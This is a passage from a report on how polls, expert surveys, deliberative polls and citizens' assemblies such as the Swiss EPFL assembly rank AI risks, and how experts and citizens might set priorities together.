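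Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so the 64% includes people with only mild concerns. For 17 of the 20 harms, most people said they were not worried at all. A government that wants to know which harms people fear intensely would need to know the share who chose the top of the scale.

People's fears about AI also don't closely match their own experience. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Job losses worried 70% of people who don't use AI at all and 54% of those who use it at work every day. This may be because regular users know AI's limits better, or because optimists are more likely to start using it.

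Other recent polls also put jobs and false information near the top. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) lists misinformation, lost jobs and data privacy as the public's main concerns, ahead of dangers to civilisation. The think tank Futurion (2026) found that people in Sweden were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment. It also found that Swedes were more worried about unemployment than people in the five countries covered by Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the US and Europe. Seismic is a non-profit that wants the public to take action on AI, so the wording of its questions is worth checking.

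The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and Japan. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with lost jobs and misuse. The mix of countries or the wording may explain the contrast with Anthropic's result. An AI that "takes control" is easier to imagine than one that destroys civilisation, and the phrase covers many milder outcomes.

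Countries also differ in how much people worry about AI, so an international average can be far from the level of worry in most of them. Among Generation Z, 40% of Americans and Indians call the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 13% in China, according to GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026).

Campaigners sometimes test which risks move people to act, rather than which ones people put first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. These results are useful for choosing a slogan but not for ranking the risks, because a message about a smaller danger can easily mobilise more people.

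### Where experts and the public agree

The public's priorities seem to differ from the experts'. Members of the MIT panel most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, and the experts polled by the UN put job losses near the bottom. But the questions differed, and a fair comparison would require asking both groups the same ones.

In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It drew the experts from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

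| Answer | US adults | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about lost jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

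Experts and the public agree about false information and bias, and majorities of both fear that the government will regulate too little. They disagree about jobs and human connection. The gap on jobs depends on the occupation. For example, 62% of experts expect fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Knowledge of self-driving technology could explain that gap, but technical knowledge seems less likely to settle how much a loss of human connection matters.

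The experts also disagree among themselves. Among male experts, 63% expect AI to be good for the US, compared with 36% of female experts. Among experts at universities, 60% have little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who work for companies. A different mix of experts would have changed the averages. Pew did not weight the answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession.

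For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 American voters to rate the likelihood and severity of 18 risks separately. Voters gave higher ratings on both than the researchers did. Both groups thought that disasters such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but would be worse if they happened.

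The clearest exception was misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons. Voters rated it more likely and more damaging than experts did, even allowing for voters' higher ratings overall. That fits Slovic's account of dread, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the voters were alarmist or the experts complacent. The expert sample was also weak, because the team emailed 8,000 researchers to recruit 120, and 99 of the 118 who finished were men. Male experts in Pew's survey were much more optimistic than female ones, so the shortage of women may explain some of the gap between experts and voters.

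Experts may differ from the public more over AI's benefits than over its risks. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 statements about AI in ten years' time, on scales where zero is neutral. For an AI that can optimise itself, the average risk rating was 30 among experts and 43 among the public, while the average benefit rating was 58 among experts and 12 among the public. Even if the two groups agreed on the risk, most of their disagreement about this statement would remain.

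For its August 2026 study *The AI Expectations Gap*, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees what they expect AI to do. It did not ask them to rank risks. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The employees thought AI could do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers said 28%.

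Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now and disagreed mostly about how fast it will improve. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reported that about a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. About 90% of staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

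Most Anthropic staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most workers expected it to be around 8% or lower, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. In Pew's earlier survey, by contrast, experts worried less about jobs than the public did. The results may differ because Pew's sample included many academics, while Anthropic's staff use the newest models all day. The two years of rapid progress between the surveys may also explain the difference. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% in that time.

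Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in high expectations of AI. They also expect much faster economic growth than the public does, so a forecast of 12% unemployment doesn't necessarily mean they would rank job losses first.

### What happened when 1,000 Americans wrote part of the list

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, tried to avoid the limits of a closed list (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). It recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the census on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results.

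Participants answered a question about "making AI safe for the public" on a wiki-survey site called All Our Ideas. The site showed them two endings to a sentence that began "I want to make sure…" and they chose the one they preferred. They could vote on as many pairs as they liked and add their own endings, which later voters also saw. CIP's staff wrote 92 of the 136 endings in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44.

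Salganik and Levy, who developed the method, point out that voting on pairs forces people to set priorities, because they can't call everything important. The vote is also hard to manipulate, since the site picks the pairs and a voter may wait a long time to see a favourite statement.

Each statement gets a score from 0 to 100. CIP describes this as a ratio of wins to losses, but Salganik and Levy's definition is more exact: the estimated chance that the statement beats another one chosen at random, for a voter chosen at random. Nobody votes on every pair, so a statistical model first estimates how much each voter values each statement. It fills the gaps with the opinions of other voters. The score for statement *i* is then

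score = 100 × the average of Φ(*i*'s value − the rival's value), over all voters and all rivals

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in value into a chance of winning. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of −1 gives 16%. Suppose there are two voters and three statements. Anna values statement A one unit above both rivals, so it has an 84% chance against each. Ben values A the same as B (50%) and one unit below C (16%). A's score is the average of 84, 84, 50 and 16, which is 58.5.

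These were the five highest and five lowest scores in CIP's vote, with the statements shortened:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for checking facts and detecting hate speech and planned violence | 64 |
| People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
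| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| People don't become too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model does "just repeat" what the user will agree with (probably a slip for "doesn't") | 37 |
| AI is dangerous and needs regulation like that for nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI is free to speak as it wishes, as people are | 33 |
| Regulations and disclaimers go, and AI runs wild | 20 |

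Participants wrote all five of the top statements. If authorship made no difference, that would happen only about one time in 330. In earlier wiki-surveys by New York City and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, participants also wrote most of the ten best-scoring ideas. Salganik and Levy attribute this partly to participants' ideas far outnumbering the organisers'. In CIP's vote, the organisers' statements outnumbered the participants' by two to one, so something else must have helped. Plain, forceful wording may have contributed. Chance may have too, because statements added late collect fewer votes and so have less certain scores. The published list gives no margins of error, and the top five scores are within four points of each other.

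CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged their scores. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, ahead of misuse, the highest-ranked type of risk. CIP concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. A simpler explanation is that oversight is a remedy for many risks at once, so a voter who fears bioweapons and one who fears biased hiring can both choose it over some third danger.

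The conclusion about regulation also needs qualifying, because voters clearly rejected letting AI "run wild" but also ranked regulating it like nuclear weapons third from last. They may have wanted moderate rules, or they may have disliked the nuclear weapons statement because it doesn't fit the start of the sentence it was meant to complete.

"Advanced AI", which includes systems taking over, ranked third among the types of risk, well ahead of the social and economic category, which includes lost jobs. The order was reversed in Anthropic's poll. The vote took place in 2023, before many people had encountered AI at work, and its question was about making AI "safe", a word that suggests accidents and misuse more than unemployment.

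### What the organisers took out

Before voting began, CIP set its rules for removing statements. It removed those that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible for it to act on. Its example of the last kind was that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL".

That rule can be defended, because CIP wanted results that AI companies could use, mainly to design tests of their models, and no test would satisfy someone who wants no AI. But a government could act on the rejected statement, at least in part, by banning some systems or stopping new ones. CIP also kept the opposite extreme, the call to scrap all regulation, and then cited its last place as evidence of what the public wants. Nobody can know where the rejected statement would have ranked. There was some support for slowing down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters favoured a slower pace of AI development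 than experts did, and 27% of Americans in Anthropic's poll put slowing development for safety among the three best ways to make AI serve humanity.

This is agenda control, even though the organisers disclosed it and may have meant well. They could have left the statement in and told OpenAI that it was outside the company's remit. But their control had limits. Although they wrote their own statements with tests of AI models in mind, participants pushed the results towards regulation and oversight, as CIP acknowledged.

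### How OpenAI responded

Six participants met OpenAI staff at a round table afterwards. One feared that AI would make people lose the ability to think critically, just as satellite navigation had stopped them from memorising routes. CIP then recommended that companies monitor the effects of AI after release, test for overreliance, show that they enforce their rules on misuse, share data on how people use AI, explain the technology better, and create lasting ways for the public to contribute.

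In its published response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needs more thorough testing and clearer explanation. It said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and pointed to work already under way, including grants to ten teams exploring democratic input to AI. It also promised to advance research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but it set no deadlines and did not commit to a particular test or to publishing data on use. OpenAI kept its earlier promise, which was only to take part, consider and respond.

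Citizens Foundation, the non-profit behind the voting platform, presents the exercise as a success in *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) but names no decision that OpenAI changed because of it. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) is more critical of the early attempts to involve the public after ChatGPT's release, arguing that companies and governments saw many of them as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their main decisions. Rose, who previously worked on public consultation at Meta, thinks growing public anger has since given companies and governments more reason to listen, and points to newer efforts by CIP, Meta and several American states.

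### Does stressing one risk crowd out another?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a test of this claim on 10,800 people in 2024, in three online experiments, two in the US and one in the US and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely and how serious each outcome was, and in the third, all three.

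Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points.

One result, from the second experiment, did suggest distraction. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

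The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people dismiss bias or lost jobs. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, which people dividing a fixed sum of money could not do. Their exposure to the headlines was also brief, and years of coverage might have a different effect. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, noted that its conclusion applies in only one direction and leaves open whether attention to immediate harms lowers concern about extinction.

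The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument and has since withdrawn it. He distinguishes individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from campaign groups' influence on policy. He thinks distraction has not happened in policy either, because groups worried about extinction and groups worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

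*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, accepts the experiments as evidence against the idea that concern about extinction distracts individuals from other AI risks. But it leaves open whether that concern diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for faulty welfare screening. To find out whether this happens often, researchers would have to compare budgets and hearings from before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

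## What does a citizens' assembly add, and what have assemblies on AI proposed?

A poll about AI mostly records first impressions that respondents don't have to defend. Members of a citizens' assembly have several days to question experts, argue with each other and agree on a text, usually a list of recommendations rather than a ranking of risks. They still have to set priorities, because they have time for only a few subjects.

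### From the lottery to the final vote

An assembly starts with two lotteries. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal for assemblies on the use of personal data, explains that organisers invite a random sample of the population and then draw the members from those who accept. The members read briefing material and question expert witnesses, who ideally disagree with each other. They then discuss the evidence in small groups, where a facilitator tries to make sure that quiet people speak too. Finally, they draft recommendations and vote on them.

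The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a review of public deliberations, recommends at least four full days of in-person meetings, run by a team at arm's length from whoever commissions the assembly. In the same review, Česnulaitytė found that the most common type, the citizens' jury or panel, had 34 members on average and met for about four days. According to Chwalisz, deliberations of all types averaged 3.7 days of meetings over 6.6 weeks, and about half took at least 12 weeks to prepare.

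Assemblies vary much more in cost than in length. Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020, had a budget of about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, with 150 members and seven sessions, cost more than €5 million, or at least €33,000 per member. Much of the money pays for recruitment, travel, hotels, facilitators and, in many assemblies, a daily payment so that people on low incomes can afford to come.

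### How 7,000 letters became 40 members

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the assembly, which the centre organised with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in assemblies, designed and ran the discussions.

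The Federal Statistical Office picked 7,000 addresses at random, and the organisers sent each person a letter with a link to a survey about AI. The survey also asked whether they would give up four days for an assembly. About one in ten (734) answered the survey, and 177 of those volunteered. The organisers thought short deadlines and the technical subject had put some people off, especially those who felt they knew little about AI.

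The table shows how people who volunteer for four days of discussion differ from people who only fill in a survey. Political views are on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and the political percentages leave out people who did not give a position.

| Group | People | University-level education | Left (0–3) | Centre (4–7) | Right (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 63.0% | 11.2% |
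| Volunteered | 177 | 49.2% | 27.3% | 65.8% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 29.7% | 62.2% | 8.1% |

To correct for this, the organisers used a weighted draw. They set targets for age, sex, education and politics, then gave each volunteer a chance of selection that would bring the group as close as possible to all the targets. About 87 of the 177 volunteers had a university-level education, but only 15 of the 40 members did. To produce that split on average, the draw would have to give each volunteer without a university-level education about 1.6 times the chance of one with it.

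The draw did less to balance the group politically. Members on the right made up 8.1% of the group, more than among the volunteers but less than among survey respondents, and the left's share rose a little further. Only 37 members gave a position, so these gaps amount to very few people. Three were on the right, and a fourth would have brought the right's share to 10.8%.

A weighted draw can only balance characteristics that the organisers measure and decide to use. The Swiss targets did not include attitudes to AI, although the survey had asked about them. Climate Assembly UK chose its members partly by how worried they were about climate change, so that the group's level of concern matched the public's. The Swiss members also tended to vote regularly, and regular voters may trust the state to solve problems more than non-voters do.

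### What the Swiss members proposed

On the first day, members agreed on rules for their discussions and heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center. They also questioned two members of parliament, one from the centre and one from the Greens. On the second day, they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that promotes technical expertise in government. They then worked in groups to write down the issues that mattered to them and held a preference vote, which left eight clusters of issues.

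On the third day, the members cut the eight issues to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. Five groups each took one issue and set objectives for it. On the last day, the members drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they disagreed. Staff edited the wording live on a large screen so that everyone could check it.

The organisers count 20 proposals, though the English version of their report prints 19. Some ask things of society and others of politicians. These are the five issues, with examples:

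- The role of the state: a new federal office for AI, and lasting funds for research.
- Access and education: training for all ages, and more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities where people meet in person.
- Work: a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and help with changing careers.
- Traceability: a label for work made by humans, and stronger copyright.
- Responsible practice: an independent body to audit AI, and a federal task force against cybercrime.

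The earlier survey gives a rough idea of how far these issues match the worries of a wider group.

| Problem | Very or extremely concerned | What the assembly did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking | 81% | Task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | Label for human work |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Lessons on data protection, audits |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | A call in the preamble to limit AI's autonomous decisions |
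| Job losses | 59% | One of the five issues |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | No proposal of its own |

Both of the top two worries were included, but neither dominated. Cybercrime made up half of one issue. The traceability proposals would help people tell human work from AI-generated work, but they deal at least as much with artists' rights as with faked news.

The survey and the assembly differed most on jobs and loss of control. Survey respondents could pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of the answers, compared with 9.1% for preventing unemployment. The assembly devoted one of its issues to work but addressed loss of control only in its preamble. Members may have changed their minds, or they may have found it easier to write proposals about retraining than about loss of control. The speakers may also have influenced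 them. The first day's talks covered how AI works, what resources it needs, open models, digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, and EPFL's summary mentions no session on loss of control.

The members set priorities by narrowing eight issues to five. But they did not rank the five, estimate what any proposal would cost, or say which proposals to fund first.

A much larger panel of about 150 people from all 27 EU countries met three times over three months to discuss democracy, with AI among the subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. It similarly ended by giving the European Commission 23 recommendations in four areas, including reliable information and safer online spaces.

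### Do people change their minds when they discuss AI?

Of the 40 Swiss members, 39 completed the exit survey, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The survey cannot show that the discussion caused this, because news or members' own use of AI might have changed their views over the same two weeks. A deliberative poll can address this with a control group that answers the same questions at the same times but doesn't take part in the discussion.

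In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran such a poll on chatbots with Meta, the owner of Facebook. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and 1,108 people in control groups. Over a weekend, participants considered 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. They met in small groups by video and agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views.

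To estimate the effect of the weekend, Chang and colleagues compared the change in each group:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Participants rated proposals on a scale that runs up to 10. For example, Americans' average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15 (figures are rounded). Support in the American control group also fell, by about 0.37 points, so the weekend accounts for only about 0.60 points of the drop. Without a control group, a report would have overstated the weekend's effect by more than half.

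The table shows some of the largest effects. A dash means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Proposal for chatbots | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15 | – | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | +0.57 | – | +0.99 | +0.51 |
| Rely mainly on the user's national organisations for information | – | +1.01 | – | – |
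| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user knows | – | – | +0.70 | – |

Discussion had a significant effect on seven of the 36 questions in Brazil, eight in Germany, 11 in Spain and four in the United States, for a total of 30 out of 144 comparisons. If discussion had no effect, about seven would have been significant by chance (144 × 0.05), so the weekend almost certainly changed some opinions, but a few of the 30 results are probably flukes. On most questions, discussion moved the average too little to detect. Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that survives counterarguments is also informative.

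Uneven participation also weakens the comparison. Only 39% of the people invited to the weekend took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots may be more willing to change their minds than people who just fill in a form. Chang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and education, but that can't fully remove a difference in temperament.

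In Spain, the share of participants who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose from 52.6% to 63.9%, and the share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, from 65.8% to 74.6%. Learning more about a risk did not make them oppose the technology. Both figures compare participants only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change may have had other causes.

Discussion sometimes makes people less favorable to AI, and it sometimes widens differences between groups. In an experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants became more opposed to facial recognition, by 0.34 points on average. In the Meta forum, support for humanlike chatbots rose among Brazilian men and fell among Brazilian women, which widened the gap between them from about seven percentage points to 14.

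An average can also hide how many people changed their minds, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) counted these changes in a discussion on vTaiwan, a Taiwanese platform for public consultation. After deliberation, 53.1% of participants had changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, compared with 30% on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

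More recent polls cover regulation and AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 members nationally and 67 in Colorado. The small Colorado sample could detect only large shifts.

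A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. The lab's announcement gives no figures for these shifts, but the pattern resembles the 2023 results, in which support fell for uses people don't know about and rose for uses they can control.

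A deliberative poll can help a government by showing which conditions would make people accept a privacy risk, whereas a poll about worries can show only that 65% of them fear for their privacy.

### Can a few dozen people speak for everyone?

Forty people are too few for a precise estimate of public opinion. Suppose 24 of them (60%) support a tax on AI providers. Even if the organisers had picked them at random, support among the whole population after the same discussions could be from about 45% to 75%. With 400 people, the range would be about 55% to 65%. This is a good reason to use a deliberative poll to measure opinion and an assembly to work out proposals.

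The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if discussion changes members' opinions, many people outside the assembly will disagree with them, and she asks why those people should accept the result. A larger sample would not answer this objection. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* replies that the result represents what the public as a whole would think under good conditions, and that the organisers draw the sample from a public that includes everyone.

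This reply is stronger when an assembly gives advice than when it makes binding decisions. A voter may be glad to know what similar people concluded after four days with the evidence, without agreeing that those people can decide on the voter's behalf. In a 2020 Pew survey cited by DemocracyNext, an average of 77% of people in France, Germany, the UK and the US thought it important for governments to create citizens' assemblies. But people can support assemblies in general and still reject a particular assembly's proposals.

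An assembly doesn't change public opinion if nobody outside hears about it. Some organisers connect the assembly to a wider public. *From Clicks to Consensus* reports that members of a 2024 German assembly on disinformation worked with online contributions from thousands of people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* expresses doubt that any short-lived group is the right focus, and argues that researchers should study the lasting publics that shape how people behave together.

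### How much can members learn in four days?

Members learn something, but not enough to settle technical questions. In Meta's forum, the share of German participants who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 39.5% to 60%. Among American participants it rose from 34% to 49.6%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models learn from rose only from 19.5% to 24.4%. Most assemblies give members more time than this two-day event did, but they would also have to consider AI risks that are much harder to understand than what a hallucination is.

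The Swiss proposal for a label shows how this can affect recommendations. Members wanted the label to prove that a human had created a work, and suggested a tamper-proof digital signature. Such a signature can show who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the signer wrote the text or copied it from a chatbot. Members were well placed to make the value judgement that people should know what a machine has made, but choosing the tool required an engineer.

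*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, an essay by a supporter of assemblies, proposes a similar division of work. It recommends that assemblies decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, and later review whether institutions acted properly. It would have specialists diagnose technical incidents, partly because sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous.

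The line is harder to draw when people rank risks, because a ranking also depends on how likely each risk is. Members need forecasts from experts who disagree, and four days may be too short to understand why they disagree. An assembly could rank the risks under each set of forecasts, so that a government can see whether the disagreement changes the ranking.

Another answer is more training. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposed a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose between sets of rules for AI models. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. But experts in government and industry would compile the training material, so more training would also give those experts more influence over the members.

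### Can organisers steer the result?

The organisers of an assembly control its agenda, as those of a conference or an online vote do. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that elites cannot easily manipulate such groups by how they frame an issue. A case from South Australia supports this. In 2016 the state government asked a citizens' jury of more than 300 people about storing the world's nuclear waste, and the jury rejected the idea by about two to one, although critics saw the process as biased. But organisers also decide whether to convene a jury at all, and the state has not convened one since, according to the Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave*.

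Participants can resist a slanted answer more easily than they can notice a missing question. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the forum's guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thought companies should not release agents yet would have had trouble saying so within those questions. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* criticizes AI companies' consultations in general on these grounds, saying that the companies keep control of the agenda and aren't bound by the results.

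Outside reviewers can improve the briefing material. For the forum on agents, academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed it for balance and accuracy. They could correct a one-sided argument about medical agents, but the companies' interest in agents had already shaped the forum's subject.

The Swiss organisers had an interest in the outcome too. In one proposal, members called for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build, as examples. Salathé, whose centre organised and co-funded the assembly, gave the opening talk, which covered Swiss initiatives. The proposal may well reflect what members already wanted. They gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, and 57% of respondents to the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology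 companies. But members could rate only the speakers they heard, and they couldn't know what a critic of university research would have said. Letting an independent body choose the witnesses would have removed the doubt about the organisers' influence.

### Cost and speed

An assembly can cost a few hundred thousand pounds, far more per opinion than a poll. That is little compared with the cost of a badly designed national programme, but it is a waste if nobody with power uses the advice. A poll is usually enough for a narrow question on which people already hold firm views.

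Software can reduce the cost by replacing facilitators. In Meta's 2023 forum, Stanford's online platform managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened when someone was rude. Participants in all four countries rated the small groups above 8 out of 10, but those ratings come only from people who agreed to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion, and expected it to be worse, if they learned that AI would help run it. The effect depended on their attitudes to AI. This is a serious drawback for an assembly about AI, because the people most worried about the technology might stay away.

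Speed is a harder problem. With 12 weeks of preparation and the average 6.6 weeks from first meeting to last, an assembly takes more than four months, not counting the time to publish a report. The Swiss report came out in February 2026, about three months after the final session. AI companies can release several new models in that time. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of assemblies, concedes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that there may not be time to begin with assemblies. She would start with a worldwide online consultation run by AI models, which could produce a draft within months. Slower discussions between people would then correct the draft, ending in a global assembly.

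How much the delay matters depends on what the members decide. A list of the most likely cyberattacks could be out of date before the last session, but people's values seem to change more slowly. After discussion in Meta's 2023 forum, no more than 5% of participants in any of the four countries thought that chatbots never need to tell users they are talking to a machine. Two years later, 90% of respondents to the Swiss survey wanted AI systems always to tell users this, and participants in the American and Indian forum on agents asked for the same. The technology had changed a great deal, but a rule based on the 2023 answers would still have had public support.

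Assemblies are too slow to respond to emergencies, but they can prepare for them. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that members agree in advance on limits to what officials may do. For example, members could decide when a government may order a company to shut down a widely used AI system, and how long the order may last before parliament has to approve it. Officials could then respond within hours, and a later assembly could judge whether they had kept to the limits.

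## Can experts and citizens set priorities together?

Most attempts to rank AI risks have asked either experts or the public. The MIT panel scored risks on a scale that the public did not help write, and voters in the Collective Intelligence Project's online poll saw no expert estimates of how likely the risks were. A government that receives both results has to combine them itself, without knowing whether the two groups would have agreed if they had talked. Some researchers have tried to bring the two groups together earlier in the process.

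### Why experts and citizens should take turns

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council argued that every step, from defining the problem to interpreting the results, needs both analysis and deliberation. It described analysis as using rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation as people exchanging views, considering evidence and trying to persuade each other. On this view, citizens or officials should not have to wait for experts to finish the analysis before they start deliberating about what to do.

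Experts who work without citizens may study the wrong harms. When the US government planned to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the risk studies covered only health. Nevadans also worried about the local economy, and many thought it unfair that a state with no nuclear power plants should take the whole country's waste. More health research would not have addressed these concerns.

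Discussion can also prompt experts to look for new facts. The National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, a chapter of the same report, describes a negotiation over drinking water. Chlorine kills germs but forms by-products that can cause cancer, so the EPA saw the problem as a choice between two risks. Some negotiators wanted to avoid the choice by keeping the natural substances that react with chlorine out of the water. They asked for more evidence, and 23 specialists briefed them. The new data showed that protecting water sources would help but not be enough. The group proposed both a rule to prevent pollution and a limit on the by-products, which nobody had expected at the start.

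Having experts and citizens set priorities together can cause political trouble. When California ranked its environmental problems, its environmental agency planned to keep the technical committees apart from the others until near the end. Participants objected that the technical committees might ignore fairness, so the agency let the committees work together earlier. The analysts then paid more attention to who bears the risks. That led to an open argument about whether fairness belongs in risk analysis, and the governor distanced himself from the findings.

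The Council admitted there was little systematic knowledge about what works. It also warned that extra rounds take time and money, and that people who benefit from delay may demand more rounds. An AI company facing new rules would have an obvious reason to do so.

### How the Carnegie Mellon method works

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University turned the principle into a procedure for ranking risks. The team included Fischhoff, who had doubted that anyone could fully separate facts from values. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) explained in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that earlier rankings had described risks too differently for people to compare them properly. Nobody had tested whether a second group would produce the same order.

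The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Experts define the risks and sort them into categories.
2. They choose the attributes that people need to compare, such as deaths per year, the worst possible event, and how far individuals can protect themselves.
3. They write a summary sheet of a few pages for each risk, always in the same format, with a table of the attributes and the range of uncertainty.
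4. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks alone.
5. Each participant says how much each attribute matters. The organisers calculate the ranking that these answers imply, and the participant compares it with the first one.
6. The participants discuss the risks in a small group and agree on a group ranking.
7. Each of them ranks the risks again in private and is free to disagree with the group.

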